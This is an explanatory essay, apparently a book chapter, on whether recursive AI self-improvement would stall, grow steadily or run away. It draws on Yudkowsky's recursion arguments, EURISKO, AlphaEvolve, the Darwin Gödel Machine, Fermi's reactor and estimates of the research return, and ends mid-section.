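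Computer chips provide the best-known measurement of how much research it takes to sustain a pace of improvement. Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to calculate an equivalent number of researchers. By this measure, maintaining the same rate of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

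The steady pace of Moore's law depended on an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers over about four decades, which is a doubling roughly every ten years. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, and each had become less productive at the measured rate, progress would have slowed to about an eighteenth of its original pace. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

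These results depend on what counts as one unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling as the same amount, whether a chip goes from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 or from one billion to two billion. Someone who counted the transistors added would conclude that researchers had become vastly more productive. Percentages are the natural choice for questions about growth rates, but "ideas are getting harder to find" then means only that a given percentage gain takes more work, not that researchers have become less able or that discoveries are running out.

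Jones argued that technology grew steadily because the population, and with it the number of researchers, was growing exponentially. The number of researchers cannot keep growing this way if births keep falling and research has already drawn in much of the available talent. A self-improving AI faces a similar constraint, because it can sustain the feedback only if its research ability improves quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty of each further improvement.

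### What limits the pace of human research

The number of researchers is the most obvious limit on the pace of research. A government can double a research budget in a year, but it cannot double the number of able physicists that quickly. It can draw people from other jobs, but then it loses the work they did there. Doubling the number of people in a field may also raise its output by only, say, half, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

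Expanding training takes even longer. A child who starts school today may need more than 20 years to become an independent scientist, and may then work for about 40. When scientists retire, much of what they know is lost, and their successors have to learn the rest almost from the beginning. As a field accumulates results, students either spend longer reaching its frontier or specialise more narrowly. Narrower specialists need more colleagues to complete a project, so communication becomes more important.

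Communication is slow because people can speak or read only a few hundred words a minute. The number of pairs who could talk to each other also grows much faster than the size of a team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among 100. Teams can manage this by dividing up the work, but then a useful fact may never reach the person who needs it. Publishing a result takes months, and papers often leave out the practical knowledge that makes an experiment work, knowledge similar to the local knowledge Hayek described.

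The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart ran into these limits when he tried to speed up his own team by having it build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that a few brilliant ideas had not been enough to make the team radically productive, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, a small group cannot get far ahead of everyone else just by having the right plan.

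Finally, experiments take time. A plant breeder who gets one harvest a year can compare more varieties each season by planting more fields, but still has to wait a year for the next harvest. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years, unless they can find an earlier sign that predicts the result. Better ideas can reduce the number of experiments needed, and simulation can replace some of them.

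An AI could avoid several of these limits. Its owners could copy a trained system in minutes, and the copies could exchange results far faster than people can talk. But an AI breeding wheat would still have to wait for each crop to grow.

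## What makes an optimisation process recursive

Engelbart's team used its own computer tools to build better ones, so its results fed back into its method. Yet the team never got far ahead of the rest of the computer industry. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart*, called the project "insufficiently recursive", and he explained what he meant by recursion in a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. If some feedback loops are too weak to matter, we need to know how strongly a process improves itself as well as whether it does.

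### Time and the level reached

In an ordinary process, the output depends on how long the process has been running. Yudkowsky writes this as

*y* = *f*(*t*)

where *y* is the total output and *t* is time. In a recursive process, the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached:

d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*)

Here d*y*/d*t* is the amount by which *y* grows per unit of time.

His example is a bond that pays $10 of interest a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, or *y* = *m* × *t*, where *m* is $10 a year. If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, each payment is larger than the last. Growth is then proportional to the total, d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*, and the total grows exponentially, as compound interest does.

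In this second equation, *m* is an interest rate, such as 5% a year, instead of a sum of money. The equation describes a different arrangement, in which the interest buys more bonds, so it doesn't follow from the first equation. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations like these.

In a longer version of the story, a man who earns $100,000 a year hears about compound interest and buys a single bond for $10,000, which pays him $500 a year. He thinks he is now using the power of recursion, since his past earnings have raised his future ones. But his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. To find out whether someone has a lasting loop, Yudkowsky imagines that $10,000 falls into the person's lap, and considers what this does to later income:

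- If the man buys a $100 bond every year, whatever happens, his income rises by $5 each year. The windfall makes no difference to it.
- If he invests 0.1% of everything he receives, $10 of the windfall goes into bonds, which adds 50 cents a year. He has a loop, but an extremely weak one.
- If he invests half of everything, $5,000 goes into bonds, which adds $250 a year. He then invests half of that as well.

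To tell whether a process is recursive, we have to imagine raising its level and work out whether it would then improve faster. This is a better test than looking at its growth curve. The man who buys a $100 bond every year has a steadily rising income, but what he earns doesn't affect how much he saves, so a windfall wouldn't make his income grow faster.

### The levels of a mind

An AI could improve several things about itself, and they don't all matter equally. Yudkowsky divides the work of solving a problem into five levels. For a person who designs a bridge, they are:

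- **Object level:** the bridge.
- **Knowledge:** facts such as how gravity works.
- **Metaknowledge:** methods of gaining knowledge, such as science and mathematics.
- **Cognitive level:** the brain circuitry that does the thinking.
- **Metacognitive level:** whatever built that circuitry, which for humans is natural selection.

Everything above the object level belongs to the meta level. People have improved their knowledge and metaknowledge, but not yet their brain circuitry.

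Suppose someone asks a very capable AI to write a chess program. Writing the program leaves the AI's own design unchanged. Now suppose the request is for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is also a programming problem, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one in itself. By doing so, it changes the system that will carry out its next task.

A professional programmer who read the post doubted that "better" has a clear meaning here. A new method might store memories faster but retrieve them more slowly, and he didn't expect to find large improvements to many standard algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could judge such trade-offs by their effect on its other work. He conceded that if the AI lacked that understanding, human programmers would probably still be doing most of the improving.

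A level that nobody can change limits what improvements at other levels can achieve. Engelbart was enthusiastic about how easily people could cut and paste text on a computer. Yudkowsky supposes that Engelbart overestimated, by a factor of ten, how much of the work of writing consists of fighting the typewriter. A tool that Engelbart expected to make writers 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive, because it does not improve the brain processes that produce good sentences and arguments. If typing takes a tenth of a writer's time, no improvement to the machine can save more than that tenth.

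But progress can continue when a level is fixed. Yudkowsky accepts that over the past ten thousand years, while brains hardly changed, knowledge led to more knowledge with a multiplier above one. People found better methods, and a growing population produced more ideas. So a fixed level caps the gains only if nobody can divide its work among more workers or find another way to do it.

Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees to show how much the cognitive level matters. Our brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Differences in brain design can therefore matter more than any amount of teaching. The comparison is good evidence that the cognitive level is powerful, but not that an AI could quickly find such improvements in its own design, since natural selection took millions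 of years to find them.

### The objection that recursion is old

Tim Tyler, who often commented on Yudkowsky's posts, thought that machines had been improving themselves for decades. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky attributed to him the argument that Moore's law already describes a recursive process, because engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. Tyler replied that he hadn't said exactly that, but would happily defend it.

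Tyler also pointed to indirect routes. People use Intel's chips to write software, run websites and design screens and keyboards, all of which Intel's engineers use. He thought the self-improving system was human civilisation as a whole, including its culture and machines.

Hanson objected more generally that growth of one kind had opened up new kinds before, and that whether a self-improving AI looks unprecedented depends on which of its features we emphasise. Possible precedents are sex, which changed how natural selection works, and farming, which supported more inventors. Yudkowsky replied that an AI changing its own basic thinking machinery would create an importantly different type of feedback loop. He argued that a description too coarse to show that loop gives no good reason to expect old trends to continue.

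Hanson also found the word "recursive" ambiguous. It could mean that growth accelerates, but nobody yet knows whether AI that improves AI would be recursive in that sense. It could also mean that several factors form a loop in which each helps the next. Some loops of this kind don't accelerate growth, so nobody yet knows whether this one would. Yudkowsky said he had a third meaning in mind. He used "adding a recursion" to mean changing a process whose output depends on time into one whose output changes at a rate that depends on its current level.

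### The test with computers from 1998 and 2018

To answer Tyler, Yudkowsky applied the windfall test to Intel. He imagined its engineers in 2008 having only computers from 1998, or having computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers couldn't copy the technology inside. He took the doubling time in Moore's law to be 18 months, and guessed that the old computers might lengthen it to 19 months and the new ones might shorten it to 17. He suspected that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing, so computing was probably not what held its research back.

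Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and asked for corrections from anyone who had. A reader who had spent two years in Intel's process engineering, which develops ways to manufacture chips, replied that more computing power did speed up progress by a large factor. Engineers had to simulate the physics of their chips, and they couldn't easily replace one fast processor with many slow ones. He guessed that with computers from ten years ahead, engineers could get through each design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how heavily Intel depended on such simulations.

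However, the same reader thought that faster computers would help manufacturing much less, because it requires many physical experiments. He conservatively assumed that they would not speed it up at all. Since manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Moore's law might then change little, even if design became far quicker. He also expected that engineers with much weaker computers would have to design new chips more slowly and cautiously.

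He also noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Each generation of faster computers made it possible to design the next, but the added complexity used up the extra speed. Computers can therefore be essential to progress in chips without accelerating it.

Yudkowsky imagined a scenario, which he didn't consider realistic, where Intel's engineers are software running on the chips they design, and the rest of the economy runs on those chips too. After 18 months of work, the engineers double the speed of their chips and start to think twice as fast. The next doubling still takes them 18 months of their own time, but only nine months by the calendar, and the one after that takes four and a half.

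If *y* is the time the engineers have experienced and *s* is the speed of their chips, Moore's law gives *s* = e^*y*, in suitable units. Their own time passes at speed *s*, so

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*

The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), reaches infinity at a finite date *C*. In the example, *C* is three years after the start, because 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months. Yudkowsky did not expect anything infinite to happen, because physics limits how fast anything can compute.

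The engineers could also get stuck. A problem that would have held up human engineers for ten years would take these engineers ten years of their own time, or about five weeks by the calendar at 100 times human speed. The example also assumes that their robots and instruments speed up along with their thinking. If only their thinking sped up, the speed of their experiments would limit their progress.

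### A matter of kind or of degree

If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. Yudkowsky guesses that computers 100 times as powerful would make the progress of Intel's human engineers about 6% faster. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, their progress would be 100 times as fast.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not said where a "fractional" influence ends and a "tremendous" one begins. Hanson could imagine a definition in a very simple model, but not in a realistic one. The objection is fair, because many cases are possible between 6% and a hundredfold, and Yudkowsky gave no reason to draw a line at any particular point. Yudkowsky also accepted that a man who invests 0.1% of his income has a real but very weak loop.

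The chip industry already has a recursive loop, so Tyler and Hanson were right that recursion is old. But loops vary in strength, depending on how much of the work the improved part does. Yudkowsky's case for something new therefore depends on improvement at the cognitive level. Earlier loops improved tools and methods or increased the number of people at work, while an AI might quickly improve whatever does most of the thinking. This would make the loop much stronger only if large improvements are available at that level and the AI can find them.

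### Compilers, EURISKO and Engelbart

Computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began, according to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015). One of the simplest candidates is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it translates and run it on itself, which makes it faster, perhaps by 50%. But the faster compiler still makes the same changes to any program, so running it on itself again produces the same compiler.

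Yudkowsky found an exception, which is a compiler that would normally run out of time before trying every possible improvement. A faster version can try more of them. If a 20% gain in speed leads to another 4%, and that to another 0.8%, the total gain approaches 25%. This improvement is recursive, but it soon dies out because each gain is only 0.2 times the previous one.

EURISKO, which the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could change much more of its own method. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for promising ideas. Some applied to a particular subject, such as circuit design, while others could change heuristics, including themselves. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and later developed "investigate cases close to extremes". It became champion at a space-war game called Traveller without having played a human before.

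Then its improvements stopped leading to further improvements. Lenat had been helping the program by weeding out its poor heuristics, but he couldn't get it any further.

Lenat explained the failure differently from Yudkowsky. He concluded that EURISKO knew too little, and that AI researchers paid too much attention to system design. He then started Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge by hand. Hanson found this explanation plausible, and pointed out that if design matters less than knowledge, an AI is less likely to become vastly more capable just by redesigning itself.

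Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most bad options. Its abilities were so weak that it soon used up the few improvements it could find. He also thought that statements entered by hand were not real knowledge, because the computer didn't understand the words in them.

Later AI has partly supported both of them. Language models do need an enormous amount of knowledge, but they learn it from text through a general method that people designed. EURISKO's failure shows that a program needs more than access to its own rules to keep improving, but it leaves open whether a much more capable program would also stall.

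Engelbart's tools helped people build better tools but didn't change their brains. The gains were also limited because his team produced only a small part of the technology it used. Yudkowsky calculates that if a group creates 1% of the progress it depends on and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%, because the rest of the world produces the other 99% no faster than before.

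Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made office workers only 10% more productive than they were with 1950s tools. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how much of the gain goes into making better tools, and that office work contributes little to that.

Tyler's broader view also applies to Engelbart. Engelbart's ideas spread, and engineers all over the world now use tools based on them to build new computers. Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse had spread worldwide, but saw this as part of ordinary economic growth. The strength of a loop therefore depends on where we draw its boundary. A weak loop inside one laboratory can be part of a stronger one that runs through a whole industry, but then no single group gets far ahead of the rest.

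### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. The models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores promising versions in a database and includes some of them in later prompts. This resembles natural selection, except that the models propose changes for a reason instead of at random.

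Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method of its type. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power.

One of AlphaEvolve's results fed back into the system itself. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the code used to train Gemini run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the total fell so little because this piece had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Google DeepMind described such gains as moderate and said that the feedback took months. People still chose the problems and how to score the answers.

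The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites more of itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

They began with a coding agent, a language model inside a program that lets it read, write and run code. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then went as follows:

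1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The system adds the agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

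After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment with Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues warned that language models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks in training, but were less likely to have seen Polyglot's. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long texts and a way to review their own work.

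In a comparison that comes close to Yudkowsky's windfall test, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, so that improved agents never took over the work of improving. This version made less progress than the full system, which suggests that better agents were better at producing further improvements. A version without an archive, which always built on the latest agent, also did worse, so the gains depended partly on the search method that people had designed.

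That search method stayed fixed, as did the language model the agents ran on. In Yudkowsky's terms, the agents improved their tools and working methods but not their cognitive level. Zhang and colleagues suggested that future agents might train new models too, but left this out of their experiment because of its cost and complexity. They also assumed that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at improving itself. Eighty rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would have continued or died out as they did with EURISKO.

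Later systems have changed some of these fixed parts. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a modest score can therefore still be a good choice of parent if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

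*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further and makes the procedure for modifying agents modifiable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as fully open-ended and credits it with gains in several fields. But if the underlying model stays the same, a better procedure for changing the agent leaves most of the thinking unchanged.

| Case | What feeds back | What stays fixed | What happened |
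|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that compiles itself | A faster compiler | The kinds of improvement it can make | One gain in speed, then little or nothing |
| EURISKO | New heuristics, including some for changing heuristics | The program's basic abilities and, in Lenat's view, its lack of everyday knowledge | Early successes with Lenat's help, then a stall |
| Engelbart's tools | Better computer tools for the people building the tools | Human brains, and the pace of outside technology | The ideas spread worldwide, but the team did not pull far ahead |
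| Chip industry | Faster computers for designing and simulating chips | Human brains, and the time needed for physical experiments | Decades of steady doubling, with ever more researchers |
| AlphaEvolve | Faster code for training the models it uses | The models during each run, and the human choice of problems and scoring | 1% less training time for Gemini, with feedback taking months |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Better tools and working methods for the agents that write the next agents | The language model and the method of choosing parents | Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot |

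## When recursive improvement dies out, grows steadily or runs away

A compiler that compiles itself soon stops improving, because each gain in speed is much smaller than the one before. If the ratio of each gain to the previous one were slightly above one, the gains would never run out. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described a nuclear reactor in which a tiny change in a similar ratio decided the outcome.

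### Fermi's reactor

A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Each new layer raised the factor, because neutrons had more chances to hit an atom before they escaped. Fermi had calculated that the factor would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers, so as the team added layer 57 they inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

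On 2 December they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off, because the factor was still below one. At a factor of 0.9, one neutron leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the chain totals ten neutrons. At 0.99 it totals 100. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi asked for another twelve inches and predicted that the level would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

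The factor was then 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was 0.06% larger than the last and doubling took more than 1,100 generations. Most neutrons fly out the moment an atom splits. If all of them had, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. But about 0.6% come from fragments that break down later, typically after some seconds. Without these delayed neutrons, the factor would have been 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived, which gave Fermi time to control it.

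Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. Fermi also understood uranium well enough to predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining, and nobody can do the equivalent for AI. The multiplication factor in Fermi's pile changed only when somebody moved a rod or added bricks, whereas each improvement to an AI may make the next one easier or harder to find. Describing this requires an equation in which the strength of the feedback depends on how capable the AI already is.

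### Three kinds of growth

Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for this purpose:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's capability, *k* sets the pace at the start, and *r* determines how the pace changes as *A* rises. Doubling *A* multiplies the pace by 2^*r*.

- If *r* is below one, the pace less than doubles. *A* keeps rising, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year.
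- If *r* is exactly one, the pace doubles too. The percentage stays the same, which is exponential growth.
- If *r* is above one, the pace more than doubles. The percentage keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which is singular growth.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.7 a year, so that the AI starts out improving at the same pace in all three cases:

| Time from the start | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
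|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 2.5 years | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 33 | Infinite after about 2.9 years |

The doubling times explain the last column. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes about a year. With *r* = 1.5, the first takes ten months, the next seven and the one after that five, each about 0.7 times as long as the last. As with the engineers running on their own chips, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the equation reaches infinity after 2.9 years. Ord takes this to mean that something missing from the equation must take over before then. He also shows that some other equations give faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity in a finite time.

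After one year the three cases are still close together, so we could not tell which one we are in from a short or noisy record of progress. With *r* = 0.5, improvement never stops, and *A* reaches 64 after 20 years. A loop whose percentage growth is fading can still improve AI a great deal, though more slowly.

Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance leads to the same three cases. Suppose the AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power is proportional to its ability, *A*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *r* is one. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *A*, the two cancel out and *r* is zero, so *A* grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as *A* rises, *r* is above one. A commenter in the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom* wrote that for intelligence to accelerate, growing optimisation power has to outweigh growing difficulty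 "at every level, or at least on average". The "on average" condition is closer to what the equation requires. A stretch of unusually hard problems would slow the AI down, but the AI would eventually get past it unless progress stopped altogether.

### When AI does all the research

The equation leaves open what *r* is for AI. The usual way to estimate it starts from Jones's 1995 model of research:

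d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

In the AI version, *A* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant.

The exponent *λ* describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *λ* is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth after efficiency doubles.

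With a fixed number of human researchers, any *β* above zero makes percentage growth fade. But suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power *C* multiplied by the software efficiency *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *L* = *CA* into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

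If *C* is constant, this is the power-law equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so growth runs away if *λ* is greater than *β*. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^*λ*. But the doubling also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows percentage growth by a factor of 2^*β*.

Researchers usually report the ratio *λ*/*β*, the research return. Most of them write it as *r*, but it isn't the exponent in the power-law equation. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, so it is a feedback multiplier measured in doublings. If it is above one, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra AI labour for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. In Fermi's pile, a factor of exactly one only keeps a chain of neutrons at the same size, because that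 factor is measured in single neutrons.

### Estimates of the research return

To estimate the research return, we need a record of how fast some kind of software improved and how much work people put into it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses an unusually detailed record for Stockfish, a free chess program. It measures progress by how much less computing later versions need to play as well as earlier ones, and effort by how many tests Stockfish's developers completed each day. The best fit was *λ* = 0.392 and *β* = 0.476, which gives a research return of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

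If AI took over all the work on a program like this, progress would slow down only gradually. The exponent *r* would be 0.916, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, a doubling would take 1.8 times as long as it did at the start. The standard error is large enough that the true research return could be above one.

A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of the software's efficiency by the growth rate of the effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, which would mean runaway growth. Erdil and colleagues consider it misleading here because it works only when both quantities are growing exponentially at steady rates.

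Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the simpler kind of calculation in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that, once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and lists a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden of about 1.2 for computer vision. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill measured effort in three fields of AI research by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three intervals extend below one.

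| Estimate | What improved | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

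Tadepalli's own figure comes from two growth rates. Each year, the software efficiency of AI models has risen about 2.5-fold and the research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The two rates are so close that measuring either slightly differently could move the result to the other side of one.

Tadepalli also objects to the standard model, in which enough weak researchers can substitute for a brilliant one. Under that model, some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI has already taken over. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all.

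In his model, growth runs away only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit growth. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. He estimates the return for capability at 3.45, well above one, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below one. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

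In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how soon a research return above one would make progress ten times as fast. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results, which gave *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that the research return doesn't fall, and that nothing else holds progress back.

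The 17-month figure also depends on the individual values of *λ* and *β*. With a *λ* of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But Jones introduced *λ* to allow for duplicated work and expected it to be at most one. If both values were halved, the research return would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. So from an estimate of the research return alone, we can tell whether progress would accelerate, but not how quickly.

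### How weak the data are

It is hard to separate *λ* from *β* because research effort and its results usually grow together. Erdil and colleagues examined 67 years of figures for the American economy. Effort and results were so closely correlated that the figures were worth only about three independent data points for this purpose. They could not even rule out that *λ* was zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. Few people believe that, but their reasons come from outside the data.

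Another problem with the AI figures is that companies were using far more computing power while they were hiring researchers, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps large training runs a lot but small ones fairly little. If computing power stopped growing, ideas like this would be worth less, so the research return would be lower than the record suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much software progress may have come from better training data instead of better algorithms. It adds that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and faster improvement would make an explosion more likely.

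Most estimates also measure how efficiently a model can be trained, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a model can be run. The estimates may be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training, such as giving a model better tools. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these models of growth at rates of a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether they would still hold if the workforce became thousands of times larger.

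Experiments need computing power too, which the simple version of the model ignores. In one calculation, described in a summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, accounting for this cuts the research return by about two-thirds, to below one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. They found that it can in their baseline model, but hardly can in a model where experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. The answer depends on how large an experiment must be to show what will work in the largest systems, and the companies have published little about that.

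The research return will not stay constant either. Chan and colleagues point out that physical limits must eventually push it below one. Suppose it starts at 1.7 and falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement in efficiency, reaching zero after a ten-billion-fold improvement. It would fall to one after efficiency had improved about 10,000-fold. Progress would accelerate until that point and slow down afterwards, so an explosion could happen but be temporary.

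Most of the central estimates are a little above one, but they are based on a few fields and on measures that may be wrong in either direction. They make runaway growth a serious possibility but don't show that it is more likely than not.

### Would it have to stall or explode?

In December 2008 Yudkowsky made a bolder claim, which needs no estimate of the research return. According to a summary of his post in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either stall or explode when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. He reasoned that feedback magnifies small differences, so growth would stay smooth and moderate only if diminishing returns almost exactly cancelled out the AI's growing ability, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

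Phil Goetz, who took part in the online discussion, found this convincing only if nothing in the process counteracted growth. Yudkowsky asked him for an example other than diminishing returns, and thought that human economies have such brakes, such as bureaucracies that grow in good times, but that an AI would not. Goetz also asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while saying that no one can calculate a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky compared this to an asteroid whose exact path we may be unable to predict, though we can still estimate how small a keyhole it would have to pass through to hit the Earth.

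The power-law equation supports part of this. Exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly one, and there is no particular reason why it should be. But the closer *r* is to one, the longer people would take to notice that growth was not quite exponential. In the example with *k* = 0.7, growth reaches infinity after 14 years if *r* is 1.1, and after 143 years if *r* is 1.01.

Another reader pointed out that *k* can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't determine whether improvement is fast or slow. If *k* were 0.007 instead of 0.7, the case with *r* = 1.5 would take 286 years to reach infinity instead of 2.9. Whether an AI improves at a human pace therefore depends on *k* as well as *r*, and an argument about feedback alone is not enough to establish that it won't.

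Steady growth is much easier to achieve if something outside the loop grows steadily. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 1. With constant computing power, percentage growth would fade. But if companies double their computing power every year, Jones's equation settles at a pace where software efficiency doubles every year too. If *β* is 0.8 instead, efficiency grows faster, but still at a steady percentage, as it does for any *β* above *λ*. This is Jones's explanation of why technology has improved so steadily, with a growing number of researchers as the outside input. Steady growth requires *β* to equal *λ* exactly only when the loop has to supply all its own growth. For AI, that would be the case if computing power stopped growing, or if AI also took over the design and construction of chips and factories.

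### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the claim into a question about what an AI gains by reinvesting better thinking. He called these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and described three positions on them, each corresponding to a different multiplication factor in the reactor.

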